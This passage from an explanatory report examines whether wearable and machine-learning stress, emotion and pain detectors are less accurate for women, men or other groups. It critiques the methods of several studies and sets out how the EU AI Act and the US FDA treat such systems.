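However, being able to tell groups apart can make a model less accurate for one of them. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) deliberately mislabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy and trained disease classifiers on the result. Where the images revealed little about group membership, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the models applied what they had learned from the correctly labelled group to everyone. Where the groups were easier to distinguish, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group. If men under-report stress, a model that can distinguish them from women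 could likewise become less accurate for men.

### When balanced data help

More data from a group reduce some of its errors but not others. Chen and colleagues describe a group's error rate with a curve of the form

error = δ + α / n^β

where n is the number of training examples from the group, α and β describe how fast the error falls, and δ is the error that remains however much data the developers collect. Suppose δ is 0.212, as for the women with the smaller heart rate response, α is 0.5 and β is 0.5. The error is then 0.312 with 25 examples, 0.262 with 100 and 0.222 with 2,500. After that, more data can achieve very little.

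A group's share of the training data may not affect a model's accuracy for that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on medical images and online comments, keeping the amount of data fixed while varying one group's share from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray model was just as accurate for older patients when its training data for this stage included none of them. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any. When the researchers adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing by type of image raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

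Their explanation is that a group's share of the data matters only if the model represents the groups differently. If the model represents sick women and sick men alike, and healthy women and healthy men alike, it can learn about one sex equally well from examples of the other. The invented heart rates fit this explanation. Before the detector subtracts resting levels, women's and men's readings in the same state overlap by only 55%, and raising women's share of the data from 20% to 50% improves the detector's accuracy for women from 0.783 to 0.845. After the subtraction, the readings overlap completely and women's share makes no difference.

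Alloula and colleagues also prove that if the two groups' features overlap by at least 1 − ε in each state, changing the mix of training data can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε, plus any change in overall accuracy. This limit is too loose to be very reassuring, because even an overlap of 93% would allow a change of 14 percentage points. The experiments are better evidence, though they used images and text rather than bodily signals.

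*Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (2025) tested how the balance of women and men in training data affects heart rate estimates from pulse recordings. The researchers trained four models on data with female to male ratios of 20:80, 50:50 and 80:20, and tested each model on six combinations of training and test data. The balanced ratio gave the smallest gap between women's and men's errors in only seven of the 24 comparisons, when about eight would be expected if the ratio had no effect. The direction of the gap depended largely on the test data. Errors were generally lower for women on two datasets but consistently higher for women on a third, whichever model and ratio the researchers used.

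### Suresh and Guttag's sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate why the cause of a gap between groups matters. Adding more women's records improves a heart attack detector that misses more cases in women. Adding more women does not help when a model rates job applicants from human assessments that undervalue women, because the assessments themselves are biased. Four of the framework's seven sources of harm are especially relevant to the errors described here.

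Representation bias arises when the training data contain too few people from a particular group. This can happen because of how researchers recruited volunteers, or because the group is a small part of the population. For example, a representative sample of adults would still include few pregnant women.

Measurement bias arises when a recorded signal or label poorly reflects what it is meant to measure, especially if its quality differs between groups. Examples would be a pulse sensor that is less precise on dark skin, or stress ratings that men and women give differently. Even when a signal is equally imprecise for every group, the prediction errors can be unequal. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that random error in a signal flattens the fitted line and pulls every prediction towards the overall average. In its example, the majority group averages 1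 and a minority half its size averages 4, so the overall average is 2. The minority is twice as far from that average as the majority, so its predictions are off by twice as much on average.

Aggregation bias arises when developers fit one model to groups whose signals relate to the outcome differently. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose diabetes. HbA1c levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and gender, so a single model of diabetic complications might not be the best for any group, even if the training data represent all groups equally.

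The threshold on raw heart rate and the signal that moves in opposite directions are clear cases of aggregation bias. The smaller reaction in women fits less well. Heart rate does relate to stress differently in the two groups, but a separate model for women would close only 0.018 of the 0.115 gap in accuracy. Calling the whole gap aggregation bias would wrongly suggest that separate models could close most of it.

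Evaluation bias arises when the test data do not represent the people who will use the model, and reporting only a single average can make it worse. With the threshold of 77, accuracy is 0.880 for men and 0.783 for women. In a test on 80% men and 20% women, overall accuracy would be 0.861, which is close to the figure for men but well above the figure for women.

The other three sources are historical bias, learning bias and deployment bias. Historical bias comes from inequalities that the data record accurately. Learning bias comes from choices made during training. For example, shrinking a model to fit a small device can make it lose patterns that are rare in the data. Deployment bias occurs when people use a model for something other than its intended purpose, as an employer might with a stress score designed for the wearer.

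In *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics*, Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues (2023) applied all seven categories to data from MyHeart Counts, an American phone and wearable study with about 50,000 participants. Only about one in ten had shared basic activity data such as step counts. The researchers trained models to predict the next day's steps from the previous 48 hours. They found the largest biases for women and for people with conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, and personalised models amplified these biases. Predicting steps differs from detecting stress, but the recruitment problem is similar because people can contribute only if they own a suitable device and agree to share its data.

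### Physiological differences without unequal errors

Groups can differ in several ways and still get equally accurate results. Suppose women's heart rates are higher than men's at rest, rise by 8 beats per minute under stress instead of 12, and vary less from moment to moment, with a standard deviation of 3.3 instead of 5. If a detector subtracts each person's resting rate and divides by that person's usual variation, the average rise is 2.4 in both groups. A threshold of 1.2 then gives a sensitivity and specificity of 0.885 for both groups. Accuracy depends on how clearly stress stands out from a person's ordinary variation and whether the model puts everyone on the same scale.

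*Comprehensive Signal Quality Evaluation of a Wearable Textile ECG Garment* (2025) tested a garment with built-in electrodes on a balanced group of women and men. It found no significant sex difference in how accurately the system detected heartbeats, even though women's and men's hearts differ in average rate and rhythm.

*Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) used wearable data to identify people with heart failure. With pulse recordings, performance was nearly the same for men (area under the ROC curve 0.885) and women (0.881), even though such recordings can reveal a person's sex almost perfectly. Fewer than 1% of the participants had heart failure, roughly 155 men and 93 women, so each area is uncertain by about 0.03 and the study could have missed a small difference between the sexes.

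## Experiments that compared model accuracy across groups

Researchers can check whether a stress model is less accurate for one group by training a single model on people from all groups, testing it on people it wasn't trained on and counting its errors separately for each group. Most of the experiments below leave out at least one of these steps, so they are weaker evidence of bias than their group comparisons suggest. Some of the differences they found favoured women.

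### Separate models for women and men

In *ECG and EEG based detection and multilevel classification of stress*, Hemakom, Atiwiwat and Israsena (2023) recorded 21 women and 19 men, all healthy university students in Thailand. The volunteers looked at a dot on a screen for five minutes, then did mental arithmetic for five minutes. They had up to 30 seconds per problem and got immediate feedback on each answer. Based on pilot tests, the problems were meant to be hard enough that nobody would get more than half right. After a two-minute break, the volunteers did five more minutes of arithmetic while a voice talked in the background.

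Hemakom and colleagues labeled stress by task, counting the first round as low stress and the second as high stress. Because the order was always the same, practice or tiredness could explain part of any difference between the rounds.

The researchers used 11 features from an ECG, including average heart rate and RMSSD, and 136 from an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. For each task, they trained one set of models on the women, one on the men and one on everybody. They tried nine versions of common classifiers and highlighted the most accurate for each group.

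| What the model had to tell apart | Always giving one answer | Women's model | Men's model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart features: rest or first round | 50% | 70.45% | 68.25% | 69.13% |
| Heart features: rest or second round | 50% | 77.20% | 71.17% | 73.25% |
| Heart features: rest or either round | 67% | 79.81% | 73.77% | 74.75% |
| Heart and brain: rest or first round | 50% | 91.40% | 90.08% | 86.13% |
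| Heart and brain: rest or second round | 50% | 92.70% | 87.58% | 87.75% |
| Heart and brain: rest or either round | 67% | 90.95% | 88.87% | 87.50% |
| Heart and brain: all three periods, single classifier | 33% | 61.62% | 61.57% | 61.00% |
| Heart and brain: all three periods, combined classifiers | 33% | 62.60% | 71.57% | 64.08% |

The highest accuracies from heart features alone were 79.81% for women and 73.77% for men, but always predicting "stress" would score 67% because two thirds of the records in that task came from arithmetic. The women's model beat that baseline by 13 percentage points and the men's by seven. Another of the men's models, a logistic regression, scored 66.87%, no better than the baseline. Telling rest from the second round is a clearer test because the two labels are equally common, and the women's model was six percentage points more accurate there too.

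A six-point gap could easily arise by chance in a sample this small. If every record is treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the gap between 79.81% and 73.77% runs from −9 to 21 points. The paper reports standard deviations of less than one point for these two accuracies, but they measure how much the results changed when the researchers split the same volunteers in different ways, not how much they would change with other volunteers.

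### How the testing method affects those figures

Hemakom and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation, which tests a model on each tenth of the data after training it on the rest. They used the same procedure to choose the number of features and the classifier settings, then reported the accuracy of the best-scoring versions. Picking the best of many results inflates the reported accuracy, especially in a small sample. For a two-period task, the mixed group had 80 records and the women had 42. If ten models all had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the best of the ten would score on average about 78% on 80 records and about 81% on 42.

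Real models make many of the same errors, so each extra model adds less inflation than this. But there were at least 90 combinations of classifier and feature count for the heart features alone, and more than 1,300 with the brain features included.

With heart and brain features, the separate models were 2.5 to 4.6 percentage points more accurate than the mixed model in the two-class tasks, averaged over all 40 people. With heart features alone, they were only 0.3 to 2.2 points more accurate. It is hard to tell whether separate models are better, because some or all of the advantage could come from their smaller samples, which made it more likely that some combination of settings would score well by chance.

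The same person's records also probably appeared in both the training and the test data. The paper describes dividing the 40 volunteers into ten subsets, but its settings for the k-nearest-neighbours classifier don't fit a division by person. This classifier labels a record by a vote among the k most similar training records, so k cannot exceed the number of training records. If the researchers had kept each woman's records together, one of the ten subsets would have contained three of the 21 women, leaving 18 for training. Those 18 would have provided 36 records for a two-period task and 54 for all three periods. The researchers tried values of k up to 37 and 55 respectively, which would work only if the software divided the records without regard to whose they were.

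The likely effect of this overlap depends on the task. When each person has one rest record and one arithmetic record, a person's other record always has the opposite label, so having it in the training data could lower the model's accuracy. When both rounds of arithmetic count as stress, however, a model can classify one round correctly by matching it to the same person's other round. The men's best model in that task used k = 1, which copies the label of the single most similar record. Its accuracy of 73.77% may therefore overestimate how well it would work for men who were not in the training data.

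The paper reports the mixed model's overall accuracy, 74.75%, but not its accuracy for each sex, which is the most relevant figure for a generic model. The overall figure could mean 80% for women and 69% for men, or 70% for women and 80% for men. The extracted features are public, so another team could retrain the mixed model, keep each person's records together and count the errors by sex.

### Explanations for women's higher accuracy

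Hemakom and colleagues suggest that women's stress was easier to detect because the women were more stressed. Judging by calendar dates, 14 of the 21 women were in the luteal phase of the menstrual cycle, when, according to the paper, they lacked the protection of high oestrogen. The experiment did not test this explanation. The paper gives no accuracies by phase, and the stress questionnaire covered the previous month rather than the arithmetic task.

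The three-period task gave the opposite result. When a final model combined the answers of several classifiers, accuracy was nine points higher for men. The paper's explanation is that low and high stress differed more in men. But the best single classifiers were equally accurate for both sexes on the same recordings, so the gap appeared only when classifiers were combined. The men's combined model also reached its best result with 103 features and only 57 records, so chance could have had a large effect. A sex difference that depends on the choice of classifier is weak evidence of a physical difference between women and men.

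In a follow-up study, *ECG and EEG based machine learning models*, Hemakom, Atiwiwat and Israsena (2024) classified mental workload and stress in men and in women at different menstrual phases. They reported that both sex and phase affected classifier performance, and that women in the follicular phase were the least stressed, which they attributed to oestrogen. This is consistent with the smaller cortisol responses that Kirschbaum and colleagues found in that phase. But classifier performance does not measure how stressed people are, because it also depends on how noisy their signals are.

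### Training on one gender and testing on the other

*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta et al., 2026) analysed 19 public datasets of skin conductance and pulse recordings, most of them from wristbands. The models predicted emotion rather than stress alone. The labels were arousal, which is how activated a person is, and valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Stress usually counts as high arousal with negative valence.

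To combine the datasets, the researchers labeled every period as high or low arousal and positive or negative valence. They used participants' own ratings where a dataset had them and otherwise inferred the labels, often from the task. Some of these labels match stress poorly. Running and jumping counted as high arousal with negative valence in one dataset, and quiet reading in WESAD had the same negative valence label as the TSST.

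The main text mentions eight datasets for the gender comparison, while the appendix lists nine, one of which contains only female nurses. The table gives F1 scores, which combine a model's sensitivity with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Ranges cover the scores for skin conductance, pulse and the two together.

| Label and test group | Trained on the same gender | Trained on the other gender | Pre-trained model: skin, pulse, both |
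|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, men | 0.51–0.56 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.56, 0.16, 0.24 |
| Arousal, women | 0.52–0.56 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.54, 0.15, 0.25 |
| Valence, men | 0.47–0.53 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.69, 0.35, 0.42 |
| Valence, women | 0.49–0.55 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.69, 0.34, 0.42 |

For arousal, the gender of the people in the training data hardly mattered. Switching it changed the score by at most 0.04 for any signal. For valence, models did much better when they were trained on the other gender, which would mean, for example, that a model trained on men works better for women than one trained on women. Singh and colleagues conclude that patterns of valence transfer well between demographic groups.

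The way they built the comparison is a more likely explanation. For the same-gender scores, they left out one dataset at a time and tested on it, using only two types of model. For the other-gender scores, they took the best result from a wider choice of models, including pre-trained ones adapted to the training group. The training and test groups probably also came from the same datasets, with the same devices and tasks, although the paper does not state this outright.

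The same odd pattern appears in comparisons unrelated to gender. With both signals, models tested on valence in real-life recordings scored 0.88 when trained on semi-realistic tasks such as job interviews, but only 0.42 when trained on other real-life recordings. Something about the same-group tests therefore seems to lower valence scores generally. This doesn't explain why arousal scores show no such gap between same-gender and other-gender training.

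An F1 score of 0.7 may also mean very little. If a fraction p of the periods are positive and a model calls every period positive, its sensitivity is 1 and a share p of its answers are correct, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This is 0.67 when p is 0.5 and 0.71 when p is 0.55. A model that ignored the signals could therefore match the valence scores, unless the researchers averaged F1 over both answers. The paper doesn't specify which version of F1 it uses.

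The last column of the table is the closest to a test of a generic model. The researchers took a model trained on 37 other people watching virtual reality videos and applied it to women and men without adjustment. The scores for the two genders never differed by more than 0.02. However, the model was very poor at estimating arousal from the pulse, so the similar scores are weak evidence that a more accurate model would work equally well for both genders.

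### What scaling each person's data removes

Before training most of these models, Singh and colleagues scaled every feature separately for each person:

scaled value = (value − person's minimum) / (person's maximum − person's minimum)

Each person's lowest value becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1. If a man's skin conductance rises from 5 to 10 microsiemens and a woman's from 2.5 to 5, both scaled signals go from 0 to 1. This removes the personal constant k in the earlier model of skin conductance, any difference in resting heart rate, and any difference in response size that affects a person's whole range.

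The similar arousal scores therefore cannot show that a model using unscaled signals would treat women and men equally. The scaling removes the differences that made the single threshold in the earlier examples unfair. It leaves differences in noise and in which signals rise or fall together.

A watch can't scale data this way on its first day, because it hasn't yet recorded the wearer's minimum and maximum. A single error can also distort the results. If movement causes one false reading of 25 microsiemens, the man's rise from 5 to 10 becomes a rise of 0.25 on the scaled range instead of 1. Scaling can remove a difference between groups, but it could also create one if a sensor produced more false readings in one group.

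The age comparison used seven datasets and divided people into those aged 18 to 25 and those over 25. Arousal models trained on the older group scored 0.43 to 0.50 on the younger group, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for models trained on younger people. When tested on the older group, models scored about the same whichever group they were trained on. These results suggest a small effect of age, but they provide little evidence about people in their sixties because the older group included everyone over 25.

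These results also contain an unexplained inconsistency. The pre-trained model's arousal score from the pulse was about 0.15 for both genders but 0.70 or more for both age groups, although the two comparisons used mostly the same datasets. Its valence score from skin conductance was 0.69 in the gender comparison but about 0.15 in the age comparison. The researchers may have counted different answers as positive in the two analyses, or one set of figures may contain an error.

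### Moving an anxiety model to another population

A model may also fail when its users come from a different country or community from the people it was trained on. *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* (Sahu, Gupta and Lone, 2025) analysed ECG and skin conductance from 102 students in India, 70 men and 32 women, recorded during a short speech, a group discussion and an interview. After each activity, the students answered five questions about their anxiety, and those who scored at least 15 out of 25 counted as anxious for the whole activity.

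When the training and test data came from the same people in the same activity, the best area under the ROC curve was 0.82 for both the speech and the interview. This probably overstates how well the models would work on new people, because each student had one label throughout an activity and a model could succeed partly by recognising the student.

Sahu and colleagues then tested models on a different activity or different people. Models trained on one activity and tested on the same students in another had best scores of 0.57 to 0.65. The researchers also trained models on their own data and tested them on two public datasets from what they call the Global North (WESAD and a study of 95 young adults that included public speaking), and vice versa. The best scores between datasets were 0.62 to 0.74. Models therefore did no worse on another population than on another activity, and using a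 speech task in both datasets did not help.

Even these scores overstate accuracy, since each was the best of up to 155 combinations of features and classifiers. They also cannot isolate the effect of population, because the sensors and labels also differed. WESAD used a chest-worn device, while the Indian students had skin conductance electrodes on their fingers. WESAD's labels were based on the task participants were doing, while the students' labels were based on their own ratings.

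Models using skin conductance transferred especially badly in some tests. Several trained on the Indian students' data labelled every WESAD recording as non-anxious, giving a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. This is probably because the two devices recorded conductance on very different scales, so a pattern fitted to one device's values did not work on the other's. If so, this is an extreme case of a shared threshold that suits one group and fails another.

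Sahu and colleagues also show that overall accuracy can hide such a failure. One of their models was 71% accurate on 703 recordings but identified only eight of the 196 anxious ones, or 4%. Its accuracy was high because most recordings were non-anxious and it classified nearly every recording that way. They therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each test, but not separately for women and men, so their results do not show whether either sex lost more accuracy.

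### One pain model tested on women and men

In *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*, Green, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained shared models to detect pain from videos of faces and counted the errors by gender. The results do not carry over directly to stress or to wearables, but they show how the choice of measure can change which group seems worse off.

The videos show 13 women and 12 men with shoulder pain. Trained coders had scored facial movements such as a lowered brow or closed eyes in all 48,398 frames, and any score above zero counted as pain. Green and colleagues trained two neural networks and two support vector machines, which draw a boundary between pain and no pain. The percentages below were calculated from their published counts of correct and incorrect answers.

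| Model | Sensitivity: men, women | Specificity: men, women | Accuracy: men, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 83.0%, 90.6% | 97.0%, 96.1% | 95.3%, 94.8% |
| Non-linear support vector machine | 81.4%, 90.5% | 99.3%, 99.0% | 97.3%, 97.0% |
| Convolutional neural network | 85.5%, 93.5% | 98.3%, 96.6% | 96.9%, 95.9% |
| Vision transformer | 94.8%, 97.4% | 98.7%, 98.0% | 98.3%, 97.9% |

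All four models were slightly more accurate for men, yet all four missed a larger share of men's pain. The two results are compatible because accuracy depends on how common pain is:

accuracy = share with pain × sensitivity + share without pain × specificity

Only 11% of the men's test frames showed pain, compared with 23% of the women's, so missed pain lowered the models' accuracy less for men. Judged by accuracy alone, the models would appear to favour men slightly, but a patient who needs help would care more about the missed pain.

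The models may have been worse at detecting pain in men because they were trained on fewer examples of it. Women supplied about two thirds of the frames with pain. The researchers duplicated and blended pain frames to balance the training data, which gave women a larger share of the data overall. A model that can tell men from women could also learn that pain is less common in the frames of men, and require stronger signs before it reports pain in a man. Both explanations could hold even if men express pain as clearly as women do.

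The most accurate of Green and colleagues' four models also had the smallest gap in sensitivity between groups, at 2.7 points. The gap was eight or nine points in the other three. Green and colleagues nevertheless describe a persistent trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

The main weakness is the test data. The researchers put frames from every person into the training, validation and test sets, and neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical. The models could therefore score highly by memorising 25 faces. With so few people, one or two men with unusual expressions could also account for much of the gap, even with thousands of frames.

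### Which designs can answer the question

Hemakom and colleagues trained separate models for women and men. Their experiment shows how well a model can detect stress in the sex it was trained on, but not how accurate a model trained mostly on men would be for women. Training on one gender and testing on the other comes closer to answering that question because it is the extreme case of underrepresentation, though commercial developers are unlikely to leave out women or men entirely.

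To test directly whether accuracy differs between groups, an experiment must use one model for all groups, test it on people it has not seen, and report sensitivity and specificity separately for each group. The pain experiment used a shared model and reported both measures by group, but it tested on people the model had already seen. The pre-trained emotion model was tested on new people, but its results by gender are F1 scores, which combine false positives and false negatives.

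The closest comparison for stress in daily life is the Garmin study by Siepe and colleagues, but the watch's score was almost unrelated to how stressed either women or men felt. A detector that flags hours at random satisfies equalised odds because its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every group, but it is useless for detecting stress.

| Experiment | Sample | Signal | Label | Test data | Difference between groups |
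|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemakom and colleagues, 2023 | 21 women, 19 men | ECG, with or without EEG | Task | Probably other records of the same people | Women's model 6 points more accurate with ECG alone; men's 9 points more accurate in one three-period test |
| Singh and colleagues, gender | 8 or 9 datasets | Skin conductance, pulse | Task or self-rating | Other gender, or a dataset left out of training | At most 0.02 in F1 for one pre-trained model |
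| Singh and colleagues, age | 7 datasets, people aged 18–25 and over 25 | Skin conductance, pulse | Task or self-rating | Other age group, or a dataset left out of training | Arousal scores for younger people lower after training on older people |
| Sahu and colleagues | 102 students in India and two public datasets | ECG, skin conductance | Self-rating; task in WESAD | A different dataset | Best area under the curve 0.62–0.74 between datasets; no comparison by sex |
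| Green and colleagues | 13 women, 12 men | Video of the face | Coded facial movements | Other frames of the same people | Sensitivity 3 to 9 points lower for men |
| Siepe and colleagues | 730 students | Garmin stress score | Self-rating | Daily life | No significant difference between women and men |

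## What wrong stress estimates cost, and what the law requires

Unequal errors between groups matter more in some uses than in others. A wearer can ignore a wrong stress score on a watch, but a missed alert may leave a patient untreated, and a false one may cause a worker to lose a shift. Legal rules also vary by use. The European Union bans most stress monitoring at work, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly looks at whether a product makes medical claims.

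### How the use decides which group loses

Suppose a fraction p of all periods are stressful, a missed one costs M and a false alarm costs F. Then

average cost per period = p × (1 − sensitivity) × M + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × F

The table uses the invented detector from earlier, which had a threshold of 79 beats a minute. Its sensitivity was 0.726 and its specificity 0.964 for men, and the two values were swapped for women. Half of all periods were stressful in that example, but the share is probably lower in ordinary life, so the table uses one in ten.

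| In 1,000 periods, 100 of them stressful | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Missed episodes | 27 | 4 |
| False alarms | 32 | 247 |
| Total cost if a miss costs the same as a false alarm | 59 | 251 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 times as much | 572 | 327 |

Women do worse if a missed case of stress and a false alarm are equally harmful, and men do worse if a miss is more than about nine times as harmful as a false alarm. The same detector would therefore be unfair mainly to women in an app that interrupts people with breathing exercises, and mainly to men in an alert meant to prevent a crisis. A developer needs to know how the detector will be used before choosing a fairness measure.

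### Consumer stress scores

If a watch misses a stress episode, the wearer may skip a rest they needed. A false alarm may cause needless worry or a cancelled run. Each error does little harm because most people can compare the score with how they feel, but errors can be frequent, as they were with Uendes's detector.

These costs are inferred, because the studies of Garmin and Whoop devices described earlier compared the readings with reported stress, not with what happened to people who got wrong scores.

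Little public information exists on how accurate these scores are by sex, age or skin tone. University researchers, not Garmin, compared women and men in the Dutch student study. Outsiders would find it hard to run a fuller test without the raw recordings. The skin tone experiments described earlier tested heart rate readings, which are only one input to a stress score. Neither EU law nor the FDA currently requires makers of consumer stress scores to publish accuracy by group.

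### Clinical and mental-health alerts

A missed clinical alert can delay treatment, while a false one leads to an unnecessary appointment and some worry. Clinicians who get too many false alerts may stop responding to alerts. Inflection Weekly's *Issue 006* (2026), a newsletter, mentions a March 2026 meta-analysis in which wearable AI for depression had a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.93. If 50 of 1,000 people were depressed, a system with those rates would find about 45 of them and raise about 67 false alarms, so only 40% of its alerts would be correct.

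Small differences in sensitivity can greatly change how many depressed people the system misses. At a sensitivity of 0.89, it misses five or six of the 50 depressed people. If its sensitivity were 0.80 for men, perhaps because it was trained on labels that understated men's distress, it would miss ten depressed men in a group of 1,000 with the same rate of depression. This calculation is hypothetical and isn't evidence that such a system has harmed men.

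### Workers, drivers and pilots

Workers cannot easily ignore a score that their employer sees. A false alarm might get someone taken off a shift or make them look unable to cope. With the invented detector, women would get nearly eight times as many false alarms as men. A missed episode of stress matters most when the person is operating something dangerous.

Companies already sell products for this purpose. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* gives examples of emotion recognition at work. The European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* cite a magazine article about sensors that link workers' brain activity to stress and focus. The Commission also warns that continuous monitoring through wearables may increase stress at work. That harm would occur even if every reading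 were correct. Unequal errors could plausibly harm workers too, but this is an inference from how the models behave.

Systems for drivers and pilots are usually designed to detect fatigue. Since July 2024, EU law has required a drowsiness warning in every new car. People could die if the system fails to warn a drowsy driver, and repeated false warnings might lead drivers to switch it off.

### Whether stress counts as an emotion under the AI Act

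The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Data from a watch can count as biometric because the Act, unlike EU data protection law, does not require that biometric data can identify a person. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines list heartbeats and ECGs as examples of biometric data.

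It is less clear whether stress counts as an emotion under the Act. The preamble lists emotions such as happiness, anger and embarrassment, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, but stress is in neither list.

The European Commission's guidelines suggest that measuring stress can count as emotion recognition. In 2025 the Commission gave the example of an employer who measures workers' anxiety from their stress levels, and treated this as banned. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a smartwatch as high-risk if it uses signals such as heart rate to monitor whether its wearer is sad, happy or bored, even if only the wearer sees the result. Companies may sell such a watch but must meet extra requirements.

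Most consumer stress scores probably fall under the definition, because an app that tells wearers they are stressed and suggests ways to calm down is very similar to the Commission's example. A maker could reply that its score measures physical strain, which is closer to fatigue than to sadness. The weak link between Garmin's score and felt stress gives this argument some support.

The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but not if they profile people. Profiling includes using software to evaluate someone's health, so the maker of a stress score probably could not use this exemption.

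Neither set of guidelines settles the matter, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the 2025 guidelines are not binding. The 2026 document is a draft, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for a final version.

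### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned companies from selling or using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to cover job applicants, contractors and volunteers, and places such as shops and cars. A university may use eye tracking to catch cheating in an online exam, but not to detect whether students are anxious.

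The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly:

- The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices. It does not cover general monitoring of stress levels, or systems that look for burnout or depression among staff.
- The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. An employer could measure the stress of someone who works with dangerous machines or chemicals if high stress would create a specific danger. The employer could not then use the data to judge that person's performance.

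Even then, the employer must limit the monitoring to what is strictly necessary and check whether something less intrusive would work. Member states may also pass stronger laws to protect workers.

Fatigue detection does not need an exception, because the Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion. A system that uses a pilot's heart rate to detect fatigue is outside these rules, while one that uses the same heart rate to detect stress is probably covered by them. An employer's stress monitor that qualifies for the safety exception will have to meet the Act's requirements on bias once they apply, but a fatigue monitor won't have to meet them as an emotion recognition system, even if it works less well for women.

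### The duty to look for bias

Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, will have to examine their data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and correct them. Their data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for. A provider would struggle to argue this for a stress model trained only on the mostly male WESAD dataset. Where appropriate, the instructions must describe how the system performs for specific groups. The Act doesn't set a maximum accuracy gap between groups or prescribe a fairness measure.

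None of these requirements is legally binding yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them shortly before that date.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty of organisations to tell people that they are using emotion recognition on them | 2 August 2026 |
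| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A company that sells at least one unit of a watch model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage companies from fixing bias. A company that redesigned its stress model in 2028 to make it fairer might have to meet all the requirements, while a competitor that left a biased model alone would not.

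### Using sensitive data to correct bias

To check whether a model works less well for one group, a company needs to know who belongs to it. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, including ethnic origin and health. The Commission's 2026 draft does not count age or gender as sensitive, so a company can compare women with men, or older wearers with younger ones, under the ordinary rules. Data on pregnancy, medication or hormonal conditions are health data. Skin tone can reveal ethnic origin, so a cautious developer would treat it as sensitive even though the law does not list it.

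The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive data to correct bias. Since 27 July 2026, a new Article 4a has extended this to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the Parliament and Council set further conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
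- The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

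These conditions protect wearers but make testing harder. The rule against sharing seems to prevent a company from handing the data to an outside auditor. Because the data must be deleted, a company may have to collect it again to check a later version of its model. However, data protection law also allows a company to use sensitive data with a person's explicit consent, so a company that tests its model on recruited volunteers may not need to rely on Article 4a.

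For companies outside the high-risk category, the article is only a permission. It states that they have no obligation to look for bias.

The Act bans systems that sort individuals by race inferred from biometric data, so a company could not avoid the problem by having a watch infer its wearer's race from the pulse and set the threshold accordingly. Companies may still label datasets they acquired lawfully, and the ban does not cover inferring sex.

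### Wellness products and medical devices in the United States

US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. Under its general wellness policy, the FDA does not enforce the device rules against low-risk products that people use only to stay healthy, and it counts stress management as one of these uses.

The FDA revised this policy in January 2026, and it now explicitly covers wearables that estimate quantities such as blood pressure and heart rate variability. Chen (2026), in *FDA General Wellness Policy Wearable Devices 2026 Guide*, links the change to confusion over a warning letter the agency sent Whoop in July 2025 about a blood pressure feature. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) lists the conditions for coverage. The sensor must not be invasive, and the readings must not pose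 a safety risk, guide medical care or replace an authorised device. The readings also must not imitate values that clinicians use, unless the maker has validated them.

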